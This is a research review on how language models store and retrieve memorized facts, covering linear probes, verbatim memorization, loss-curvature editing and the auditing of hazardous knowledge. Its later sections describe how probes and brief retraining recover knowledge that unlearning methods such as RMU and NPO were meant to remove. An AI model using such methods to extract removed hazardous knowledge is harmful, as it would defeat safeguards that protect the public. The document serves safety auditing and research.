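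One study defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output or from its hidden states. The output scores were the probability that the model would generate the answer, with and without an adjustment for length, and the probability that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The hidden-state score came from a linear probe trained to classify question-answer pairs as right or wrong, using questions that did not overlap with the test.

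One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Generation probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, the "True" method in five, and the probe in all eight. A random ordering would get all eight pairs right 1 time in 15, so this example alone is weak evidence.

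The probe beat the best output-based score for all four relations in all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama-3-8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

### Judging an answer and producing one

Producing an answer is harder than judging one, for several reasons. Naming one of 10,000 equally likely authors requires about 13 bits of information, while judging one candidate requires a single bit. Being given a candidate such as "Volvo Buses" also lets the model retrieve what it has stored about that company, including associations that "Volvo B58" alone might not trigger. And a model generates its answer token by token, so it rarely produces a right answer whose first token is unlikely. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90% chance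 of not appearing in 1,000 attempts.

The probe also has a simpler task than a relational map. A map has to turn the subject's state into the answer itself, whereas the probe needs only a single direction for "this answer is correct". The probe's success on spouses therefore doesn't imply that the spouse's name was readable beforehand.

Gekhman and colleagues also found this advantage of judging in the model's output, where asking the model whether an answer was true ranked answers better than generation probability did in every setting. The average gap of 40% is in addition to this advantage, because they measured the gap against the best output-based score.

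*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) disputes how much of this knowledge is hidden. In a test with exact labels, it ranked answers by the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", without training a probe. Using a probe raised the ranking score (1 is perfect) by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion weights, but by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion. The models ranked the answers well but put the boundary between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place, an error that adjusting a single number could correct. The misplaced boundary explains wrong verdicts better than it explains the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because they compared rankings, which don't depend on a boundary.

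The same paper also reports that when the candidates were answers a model had generated, a simple classifier using ten surface features of the answer matched or beat the probes on new kinds of questions. If researchers add a correct answer by hand, a probe might similarly favour it because its wording differs from the model's own attempts. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites related work in which predictors trained on past answers from several models judged correctness about as well as probes made for one model. Probes may therefore detect, in part, general clues to whether an answer is right that are available without the model's hidden states.

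## Text memorized word for word

The wording of facts in the training text matters a great deal, but researchers who study finished language models can't control it. A model can learn to continue a biography word for word (verbatim memorization) yet fail to answer a simple question about the person. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used probes to find out why. Their experiments are among the most direct tests of whether a model can memorize facts without storing them in a linearly readable form.

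### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each one a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They drew the first five independently and at random, and set the city of work to the location of the employer's headquarters. Each person's biography has one sentence per attribute, and each sentence comes from one of about 50 templates. One biography starts with "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and ends with her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

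In the basic dataset, each person has one biography, the attributes always appear in the same order, and the name occurs only in the first sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a language model with 124 million weights from scratch on only these biographies, going through them about 540 times. Given the preceding text, the model predicted the first token of an attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies it had memorized just as well.

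The model got 9.7% of these questions right, and even that overstates its ability to answer them. It did best on birth dates, which always came right after the name, but got only 33% of them. Always answering "New York" would be right for about 14% of the cities of work. With those two scores and zero on the other four attributes, the average would already be about 8%. A model with 682 million weights, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed.

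When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy rose to 96.6%. The total amount of training stayed the same, so the model saw each version only about a fifth as often. Rewording and shuffling also helped separately, but a single shuffled biography did not:

| Biographies per person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
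| One, in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in random order | 96.6% |

No rule predicts a person's employer in any of these datasets, so the model that answers the questions relies on memorized facts just as much as the model that can't. The two differ only in how their training text presented those facts.

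A model can learn to answer questions about a fact without seeing that fact presented in varied ways. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about only that group. Accuracy for the people with a single shuffled biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their text had not changed. When questions about half of the people were instead mixed into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with one fixed biography per person.

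### Probing at each point in the text

Allen-Zhu and Li fed the models the biographies again and took the last layer's hidden state at six positions, each just before one of the attributes. At every position, they used a linear classifier to predict all six attributes, including those still to come. If the classifier can predict the employer right after the person's name, the model has connected the employer directly to the name.

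This position-based probe is only nearly linear, because Allen-Zhu and Li trained a small change to the model's input embeddings along with the classifier. The change could shift each token's embedding only along two directions shared by all tokens, which takes about 102,000 trainable numbers. But the shifted embeddings pass through all twelve layers before reaching the classifier, so the probe as a whole isn't linear. Allowing four directions instead of two made little difference.

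When each person had one fixed biography, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time early in the text, hardly better than the 1.5% from always guessing the most common answer. Just before the employer's name, it was right almost 100% of the time. When each person had five reworded and shuffled biographies, it was right 99.9% of the time from the first position, before the text had mentioned any attribute.

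Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model trained on fixed biographies follows a "flawed logic". It learns that someone with this birthday, university and major works at Meta, rather than that Anya works at Meta. Training doesn't discourage this, because the other attributes always come before the employer. In a variant where the university always preceded the major but the rest of the order varied, the probe for the major became much more accurate once the university had appeared. Repeating the full name in every sentence, without any rewording, raised the early accuracy for employers to more than 50%.

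A second probe used only the person's name as input. Its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions, so the facts that were easy to read from the name were also the ones these models could use to answer questions after fine-tuning.

The near-perfect score just before the employer's name is expected, because the model is about to produce that name and its output layer is linear. But the score shows that memorizing a text word for word doesn't make its facts permanently unreadable to a linear probe, since the same fact goes from unreadable to almost perfectly readable within a few sentences, with no change in the weights.

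### A different cue or a nonlinear code

The 2% could mean that the hidden state early in the biography contains the employer in a nonlinear form, as premise 4 would suggest. It could also mean that the hidden state doesn't contain the employer at all, because the model retrieves that fact only when the rest of the biography supplies the right cue.

A linear associative memory illustrates the second explanation. If training stored Anya's employer under a key made from her birthday, university and major, her name alone is the wrong key and retrieves mostly noise. A probe of any kind would then not find her employer in the hidden state, even though the association is in the weights. One could still recover the employer by giving the model her name and letting it recite the biography up to that point.

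A nonlinear probe at the early position, tested on held-out people, would help distinguish between the explanations. If it clearly outperformed the linear probe, the employer would be encoded there nonlinearly. If both probes performed at chance, the employer would probably not be encoded there, though it could still be encoded too irregularly for a probe to learn from other people's examples.

Allen-Zhu and Li came close to this test. They also let the probe make small changes to the model's attention matrices, which gives it more freedom than a linear classifier has, and saw no significant improvement. In some of their fine-tuning experiments, every weight in the network could change, and the model learned the training questions almost perfectly but still failed on questions about the other half of the people. If the model had a usable nonlinear code shared across people, at least some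 of these methods should have been able to find it.

### Restoring the cue

Another way to separate the explanations is to supply the missing cue and see whether the model then recalls the fact. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, using invented pairs of countries and capitals. One copy of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, first learned 1,000 of these facts only as statements of the form "The capital of A is B." Another copy learned the same facts in five forms, including questions and dialogues. Both copies then had identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

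Both copies completed "The capital of X is" correctly for more than 99% of the new facts they were tested on. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen before, the copy trained only on statements got 0% right and the other got 97.7%. Training the failing copy four times as long on the new facts didn't help.

Jang and colleagues then replaced the failing copy's hidden state at the last token of the list entry with the state that the same copy produces at the end of "The capital of X is". Doing this in an early layer raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. A state taken from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%. That state can't contain the capital of X in linear or nonlinear form, so it must supply the cue, and the later layers then retrieve the capital. Replacing the state at the country's name instead had no effect.

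A single direction made up most of the missing cue. Jang and colleagues computed it by comparing prompts that don't mention capitals, such as "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". Adding this direction to the failing state raised accuracy to 92.1%. During training, they also shifted the hidden state before each answer towards the states produced by other forms of request, without changing the training sentences. The model later answered "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% without the shift.

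This is strong evidence for the cue explanation when a model appears to lack a memorized fact. However, the cue was much simpler than in the biographies. It was mainly the last few words before the answer, and putting 30 unrelated tokens before the request made almost no difference. In the fixed biographies, recalling the employer seems to depend on details from several earlier sentences, and those details differ from person to person. Jang and colleagues also caution that the state before the answer does not explain every failure to retrieve a fact.

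### How easily a fact can change its cue

Allen-Zhu and Li write that a model that has memorized text word for word "may never be fine-tuned to extract knowledge". Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found a case where very little fine-tuning was enough to extract it. They had language models memorize invented facts in the form "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless token that stands for "mother". Given only the first person's name, the model assigned the second person's name a probability near zero, so recall depended on [X].

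They then fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights on 50 of the 100 facts for each relation, using one meaningful question. The model answered correctly for 76% of the other facts, even when the question was reworded. For the relation between books and authors, training on a single fact eight times was enough for the model to answer the same question correctly about all the remaining facts, and to get about 75% right when the question was reworded.

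The difference probably comes from the cue. All of Wu and colleagues' facts for one relation share the token [X], so connecting a new question to [X] makes all of them retrievable at once. In a fixed biography, the cue for Anya's employer includes her birthday and university, so learning to answer a question about someone else does little to help the model retrieve Anya's employer. Wu and colleagues also started with models that had already learned ordinary language, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's model had learned only biographies.

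Variety also mattered in *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025), which trained tiny transformers on 100 random pairs of tokens embedded in ten kinds of surrounding text. When each pair appeared in only a few kinds of text, the transformers recalled it perfectly in those, but in some setups they failed to recall it in any other. More variety fixed this but slowed learning. The failures came from the input embeddings and the output layer together. When both were taken from a model trained on varied text, the rest of the network could learn facts from the less varied data and recall them in new contexts.

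Even a trivial change in presentation can help. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization*, a 2025 paper on continued training, raised the share of exactly correct answers from 7.1% to 24.3% by altering only the formatting of biographies, for instance by inserting random spaces. The training text for *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorization, was more ordinary and included biographies. When the eight-billion-weight model was trained on paraphrases instead of the original biographies, an attacker who knew only a person's name could extract facts more accurately. Weaker attacks extracted more from the model trained on the originals.

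Paraphrases may also take up room in the weights. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, trained small models on facts about 15,000 invented people until the models' capacity ran short. A model trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts. When the training data also contained the same facts as questions and answers, recall in the biography format fell to 18.8%, while the model answered the questions almost perfectly. The two formats competed for capacity instead of sharing one stored copy. A count of facts per weight, as in premise 1, may therefore depend on how many separate cues each fact needs.

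The gap between reciting and answering persists in much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original text leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25% to 33%. The recall test was strict, requiring a model to answer four questions about each fact, including two in the reverse direction. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly.

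The leading models stored facts about popular and rarely viewed topics at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rate was often more than 25 points lower for the rarely viewed topics. This suggests another reason why linear maps do worse on rarely mentioned facts. An obscure fact may occur in only a few wordings, so the subject's name alone may not be enough to retrieve it. However, Calderon and colleagues studied only the models' answers, not their hidden states.

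### Recitation and the curvature of the loss

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for verbatim memorization in the weights. Their method relies on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The curvature of the loss measures how steeply it rises when the weights move a little in a given direction.

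Earlier work found high curvature around individual memorized examples, because a small disturbance is enough to break exact recall. But each memorized passage depends on its own directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for a single passage in a million and 0 for all other texts, while another has a curvature of 1 for half of all texts. Averaged over all texts, the first has a curvature of 0.001 and the second 0.5. So in an average over many texts, the weights used for recitation should be in the flattest directions.

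To find these directions, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. For each MLP weight matrix W they studied, they recorded the vector a that enters the matrix. They also recorded the gradient g, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in the matrix's output. From these they computed two averages:

A = average of aaᵀ

G = average of ggᵀ

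The eigenvectors of A are directions v₁, v₂, … at right angles to one another, and each has an eigenvalue μ that measures how strong the inputs typically are along it. The eigenvectors u of G have eigenvalues λ that measure how sensitive the loss is to the output along them. One can rewrite the whole matrix in terms of these directions:

W = sum over all i and j of C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j

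Each term is an outer product, like a stored pair in a linear associative memory. It reads the input along v_j and writes to the output along u_i. Its curvature is approximately λ_i × μ_j, which is high only if inputs are often strong along v_j and the loss is sensitive to changes in the output along u_i. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature terms that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two matrices in each of three MLP layers.

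In the recitation tests, the model received 64 tokens of a passage it had memorized and had to produce the next 48 exactly. It also had to supply the last eight tokens of well-known historical quotations.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Completing quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% |
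| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |

The edit nearly eliminated recitation, even of quotations that Merullo and colleagues had not used to choose its settings. It impaired fact recall less and left logical reasoning mostly intact, though the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Arithmetic suffered more than fact recall. On one problem about sheep, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning exactly, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized its sums or whether arithmetic needs precise mechanisms that the model rarely uses for other text.

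The edit also reduced accuracy more on rarer facts. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the unedited model, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. Linear maps also work far better for largest cities than for chief executives. These results suggest, but do not show, that the flat directions hold facts in a nonlinear form.

The curvature results don't support that conclusion, because they measure how widely the model uses a piece of its weights, not what the resulting hidden state looks like. Suppose a linear associative memory stores two capitals, one that comes up in one of every thousand texts and another that comes up in one of every million. The outer product for the obscure capital has much lower average curvature, since it rarely affects the loss. Yet when its key comes up, the memory returns the right answer vector, and a dot product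 reads it as easily as the famous one. Removing the lowest-curvature term would erase the obscure capital even though it was easy to read.

Weights can also have high curvature when a linear probe can't read what they compute. For example, a model might use the same weights in half of all texts to compute something like the equal-entries property from the opening section.

Merullo and colleagues did find a difference in the activations at layer 22, where the inputs to the MLP were on average 23% stronger along the flattest half of the directions for memorized passages than for other text. This might help detect that a model is reciting, but it doesn't show whether a probe could read a particular fact from the recited text. Answering that would require comparing linear and nonlinear probes on the unedited model, both for facts that the edit destroys and for facts that survive it.

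## Checking a model for memorized hazardous knowledge

A probe for hazardous knowledge in a language model may detect only that a prompt is about a dangerous subject, that the model recognizes a correct answer when the prompt supplies one, or a specific fact that the model has retrieved from its weights. Auditors checking for memorized knowledge need evidence of specific facts, but many safety probes detect only the subject.

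### Subjects, answers and facts

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful requests in four models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and 200 harmful ones that use the same alarming words. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a classifier given only the text, so the probes were detecting more than keywords.

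For some models, most of this advantage disappeared on prompts from a different collection, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos also applied the same probes to distilled versions of the models, which had been trained further on reasoning written by a stronger model. AUROCs changed by no more than 0.042, but the probes now flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

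The labels in these tests describe the request, so they would be the same whether or not the model knew the answer. A probe could probably still score well on a model that had never read any hazardous text, as long as the model understood what the request was about. A high score therefore isn't evidence that the model has memorized a specific dangerous fact.

For the same reason, a nonlinear probe that detects harmful requests better doesn't show that models store hazardous facts nonlinearly. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding products of neuron activations to a linear probe improved accuracy by up to 10% on particular categories of harmful prompt. That result is about how models represent kinds of request rather than how they store facts.

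Recognizing a correct answer is better evidence of memory. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, studied OLMo 2, whose training text is public, so they could look for people and things that it names exactly once. On multiple-choice questions about them, with four options each, the model with seven billion weights chose correctly 54% of the time. A classifier that read the model's hidden state for each option chose correctly 76% of the time. The gap shrank from 22 points to 11 in the model with 32 billion weights. (The 84% that Ye and colleagues emphasize is the average score a linear probe gave to correct answers, not the share of questions it got right.)

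Part of this gap comes from the method. The 54% averages eleven answers per question, ten drawn at random from the model's probabilities, and the option with the highest probability would probably be correct more often. The classifier can also use clues in the options. On questions about events after the model's training, it chose correctly 28% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and question set, compared with 25% for guessing. Ye and colleagues had kept only questions that the models could not answer without seeing the options. A recognition test therefore needs a comparison with facts the model can't have memorized.

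### The WMDP benchmark and unlearning

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions, which cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions test related knowledge that is not itself dangerous, on the assumption that a model that can't answer them also lacks the dangerous knowledge.

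Researchers often use WMDP to evaluate unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a setup with two collections of text. The forget set contains the papers and documents whose content the model should forget, and the retain set contains encyclopedia articles used to preserve general knowledge. RMU, the method introduced with WMDP, pushes the hidden states produced by the forget set towards a random vector and is meant to leave those produced by the retain set unchanged.

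A multiple-choice score can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer to the biology questions is right 46% of the time. They therefore also used a subset of 868 questions, which excluded those that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another version of the test, the model scored each answer separately without seeing the alternatives.

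This shortcut makes the scores of unlearned models hard to interpret. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* cites scores of 31% after RMU and about 42% after two other methods, SimNPO and NPO. Someone who knew no biology could beat all three by choosing the longest answer, so the scores don't show that the knowledge is still there. They also don't show that it is gone, because unlearning may only have disrupted how the model chooses among options.

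### What remains after unlearning

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* trained a probe on each layer of models that had gone through unlearning, to look for knowledge that their outputs didn't show. Each probe started as a copy of the model's output matrix and learned to generate answers token by token from that layer's hidden states. It was trained on 80% of the questions about the removed material and tested on the other 20%. The tests used three models with one to seven billion weights and three kinds of material: invented authors, news articles and the WMDP biology questions, rewritten without answer options.

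For almost all unlearning methods, probes recovered more about the invented authors from the hidden states than the models revealed in their output. On the news articles, the models' output reproduced almost none of the original wording under the most effective methods, but probes at several layers still recovered a significant amount. One question was what year a party for Elton John and David Furnish took place. After three different unlearning methods, the models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a probe on a late layer gave the correct answer, 2005, all three times. On the biology questions, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice score of the methods compared, but a probe that could generate answers freely recovered more after RMU than after NPO or SimNPO.

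The paper contrasts this leakage with the results of earlier linear probes, which had found little knowledge left after RMU. The new probe also appears to be linear, since it replaces one output matrix with another, so the contrast doesn't seem to support premise 4, that networks store memorized items nonlinearly. The main difference is that the new probe generates answers, while the earlier ones chose among four options.

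The paper's own theory describes information that is linearly readable. Suppose moving the hidden state along some direction v raises every token's score by the same amount, say from (2, 1, 0) to (5, 4, 3). Token probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the output doesn't change. A model could therefore store a fact along v without it affecting the output, but a linear probe would easily read it by taking a dot product with v.

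The experiment lacks a control model that never saw the removed material, so we can't know how many answers the probe could have learned or guessed without the model's memory. The 400 questions about invented authors cover only 20 people. Unless all the questions about an author are in either the training set or the test set, the probe can learn that author's country or genre from the training questions and use it on the test questions.

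Models can also differ internally when their behaviour is nearly identical from the start. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of a language model only safety training. They trained another copy on 1,000 harmful responses before giving it the same safety training. They repeated this for three model sizes, and on average every version complied with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test.

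They then translated intermediate hidden states into lists of the 20 highest-scoring tokens, using a readout based on Jacobians, as the relational maps were. Another language model judged which tokens named a harmful goal or means relevant to the request. Copies with a harmful history had more of these tokens at all three sizes, but the largest average difference was only 0.11 tokens per list. The difference also depended on the readout. In one set of runs, it was 0.10 to 0.12 with the Jacobian readout but between −0.01 and 0.05 with the model's output matrix alone.

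The histories also affected later behaviour. After both copies of the middle-sized model trained on the same 200 harmful examples, the copy with the harmful history complied with 45% of requests and the other with 33%. The difference disappeared by 800 examples. In the largest model, the gap after 200 examples was four percentage points, smaller than the variation between runs.

These results show that a refusal test can miss differences between models, but they are much weaker evidence about memorized facts. One of the words that Yang and colleagues read from inside a model that refused was "phishing". A model needs that concept to understand and refuse a request about phishing, so its presence doesn't show that the model has memorized any particular technique.

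### Relearning and filtered training data

Auditors can train an unlearned model a little further and measure how quickly the knowledge returns, instead of reading its hidden states. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, models continued news articles after 75 steps of this training, and a score from 0 to 100 measured how closely their text matched the original. With the unlearning method NPO, the score was 56.3 before unlearning, 0.3 after it and 41.5 after relearning. A new method that trains the model against probes lowered the score after relearning to 26.8.

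Fast recovery suggests that the weights still held the text, but some of the recovery may be new learning. With SimNPO, the score was 56.3 before unlearning and 78.9 after relearning, so the extra training must have taught the model something new. A cleaner test would retrain the model on some facts and ask about others that can't be inferred from them.

Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues did this for models with 6.9 billion weights, removing about 8% to 9% of documents in their stricter version. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects and scored at chance on the biology questions without answer options. They resisted relearning the material through 300 million tokens of further training on related scientific text. Circuit breaking instead scrambles hidden states to erase linearly encoded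 information. It quickly lost its effect even when the further training used harmless encyclopedia articles, so the weights must have kept much of the information it had hidden.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, filtered models performed well. An auditor testing memory therefore has to keep the answer, and anything that implies it, out of the text being probed.

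A November 2026 study used medicine as a harmless stand-in to compare filtering with unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models with up to one billion weights on text from which they had removed medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on everything. In DETER, their own method, training on the filtered text alternates with occasional steps that make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The results for the largest model were:

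| Treatment | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Removing individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Removing documents, with DETER | 2.09 million |

The filtered medical model caught up after only 100,000 tokens, far fewer than the 300 million in the biology study, but the two studies measured different things. A hundred thousand tokens can't contain most of the facts in the removed documents, so the medical model must have caught up largely by adjusting to the style and vocabulary of medical papers. In the biology study, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer specific questions.

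The table also shows why relearning speed alone can't reveal what a model has stored. The DETER model needed about 20 times as much text as the model whose training had only left out the documents, because DETER's training had made medical text harder to learn. Slow relearning can mean that training made a subject harder for the model to learn, and fast relearning can mean that the model already knew related material. To interpret either result, auditors need a comparison model that was never trained on the facts.

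*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford found filtering training data reduced performance on the removed subject more as models grew to 1.8 billion weights. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering as safer than current safeguards applied after training, but notes that classifiers have difficulty with information that has both harmful and legitimate uses.

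### An audit with planted facts

Auditors can find out what their probes miss by planting harmless facts in a model's training text. Suppose they invent 20,000 lighthouses and randomly give each one a red, green, white or yellow lamp. The training text mentions half of the lighthouses 8 times each and the other half 400 times each. Within each half, the text repeats a single sentence about each of 5,000 lighthouses and varies the wording for the other 5,000. A control model trains on the same text with the colours left out, so it can learn the names but not the colours.

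For each of the four groups, the auditors train a linear probe and a small MLP on 4,000 lighthouses and test them on the remaining 1,000. Only the test results count, because a probe could memorize the colours of the lighthouses it was trained on. Guessing gets 25% right, and a single useless probe would exceed 28% only about one time in 70. But if the auditors try two kinds of probe on 30 layers at three positions, the best of the 180 results could easily reach 29% by luck. So they should choose the layer using only the training lighthouses, as Tsatsos did with harmful requests.

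The three positions are the end of the lighthouse's name, the end of a question about its lamp and the point just before the colour in the planted sentence. The auditors also need to test the model's own answers. They ask it for the colours directly and let it complete the planted sentences. They also train a separate copy to answer questions about 4,000 lighthouses, then ask it about the other 1,000. Since the colours are random, this training can't reveal the colours of the other 1,000, and the control model should stay at 25% accuracy.

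Random colours also mean that the MLP can succeed on held-out lighthouses only by reading the hidden state. The possible patterns of results would support different conclusions:

| Result on held-out lighthouses | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The linear probe succeeds at the name, and the control model stays at 25% | The model has memorized colours and retrieves them from the name in a linearly readable form |
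| The probe succeeds equally well on both models | The test gives away the colours, so there is no evidence of memory |
| The MLP succeeds and the linear probe fails, even with more training examples, and the control stays at 25% | The hidden state contains the colours in a nonlinear form, as premise 4 predicts |
| Both probes fail at the name and the question, but the linear probe succeeds in the planted sentence | The weights hold the colours, but only the original wording retrieves them |
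| Both probes fail everywhere, but the model answers correctly after training on other lighthouses | The weights hold the colours, but the audit used the wrong prompts or its probes were inadequate |
| Every test stays at 25% | There is no sign of memory, and the value of this depends on how well the same tests find facts the model does hold |

The four groups should be analysed separately. Linear probes will probably do best on lighthouses that the text mentions often and in varied wording, given earlier results on invented biographies and on how often facts occur in training text. The average over all 20,000 could then be high even if the probe missed most of the rarely mentioned ones.

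The auditors should also train a probe on the frequently mentioned lighthouses and test it on the rare ones. In a real audit, they don't know which rare facts the model has memorized, so they have to train the probe on facts they can confirm. A direction that works for well-known facts may not work for obscure ones, even if each group is linearly readable on its own. The auditors can then apply an unlearning method to the planted facts and repeat these tests, knowing exactly what the method was supposed to remove.

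### What one probe result is worth

A positive result from a linear probe is strong evidence that a model has memorized a fact if the test includes held-out facts and a control model. Without those controls, the probe may have detected only the subject or a plausible answer. Even with them, the result doesn't show that the model would give the fact to a user, because the direction the probe uses may have little or no effect on the model's output.

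The value of a negative result depends on how often the probe finds facts of the same kind that the model is known to hold. Suppose that planted facts show a detection rate of 95% for frequent facts and 40% for rare ones, with false alarms on 5% of facts the model never saw. These numbers are made up. If the auditors initially think there is a 50% chance that the model has memorized a particular fact, the results change their estimate as follows:

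| Kind of fact | Chance it is memorized after a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 95% | 5% |
| Rare | 89% | 39% |

A positive probe result is almost as strong evidence of memorization for a rare fact as for a frequent one. A negative result is nearly conclusive evidence that the model hasn't memorized a frequent fact, but it barely lowers the probability that the model has memorized a rare one. This is true whether the probe misses rare facts because they are stored nonlinearly or because the prompt doesn't retrieve them.

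A single rare fact is even harder to check for, because there may be no comparable facts on which to train and test a probe. With a thousand lighthouses, auditors can distinguish 35% accuracy from the 25% expected by chance, but a useless probe would still be right about a single lighthouse's colour a quarter of the time. A general probe for true statements would test only whether the model recognises the fact when it is stated. The fact may also have appeared in only one wording, which the auditors may not know.

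Evaluators with access to the training text may learn more from searching it than from a negative probe result, because a model can't memorize an arbitrary fact that its training text never contained. The search has to cover paraphrases as well as exact wording, because string matching can miss facts expressed in other words, as Ye and colleagues point out.
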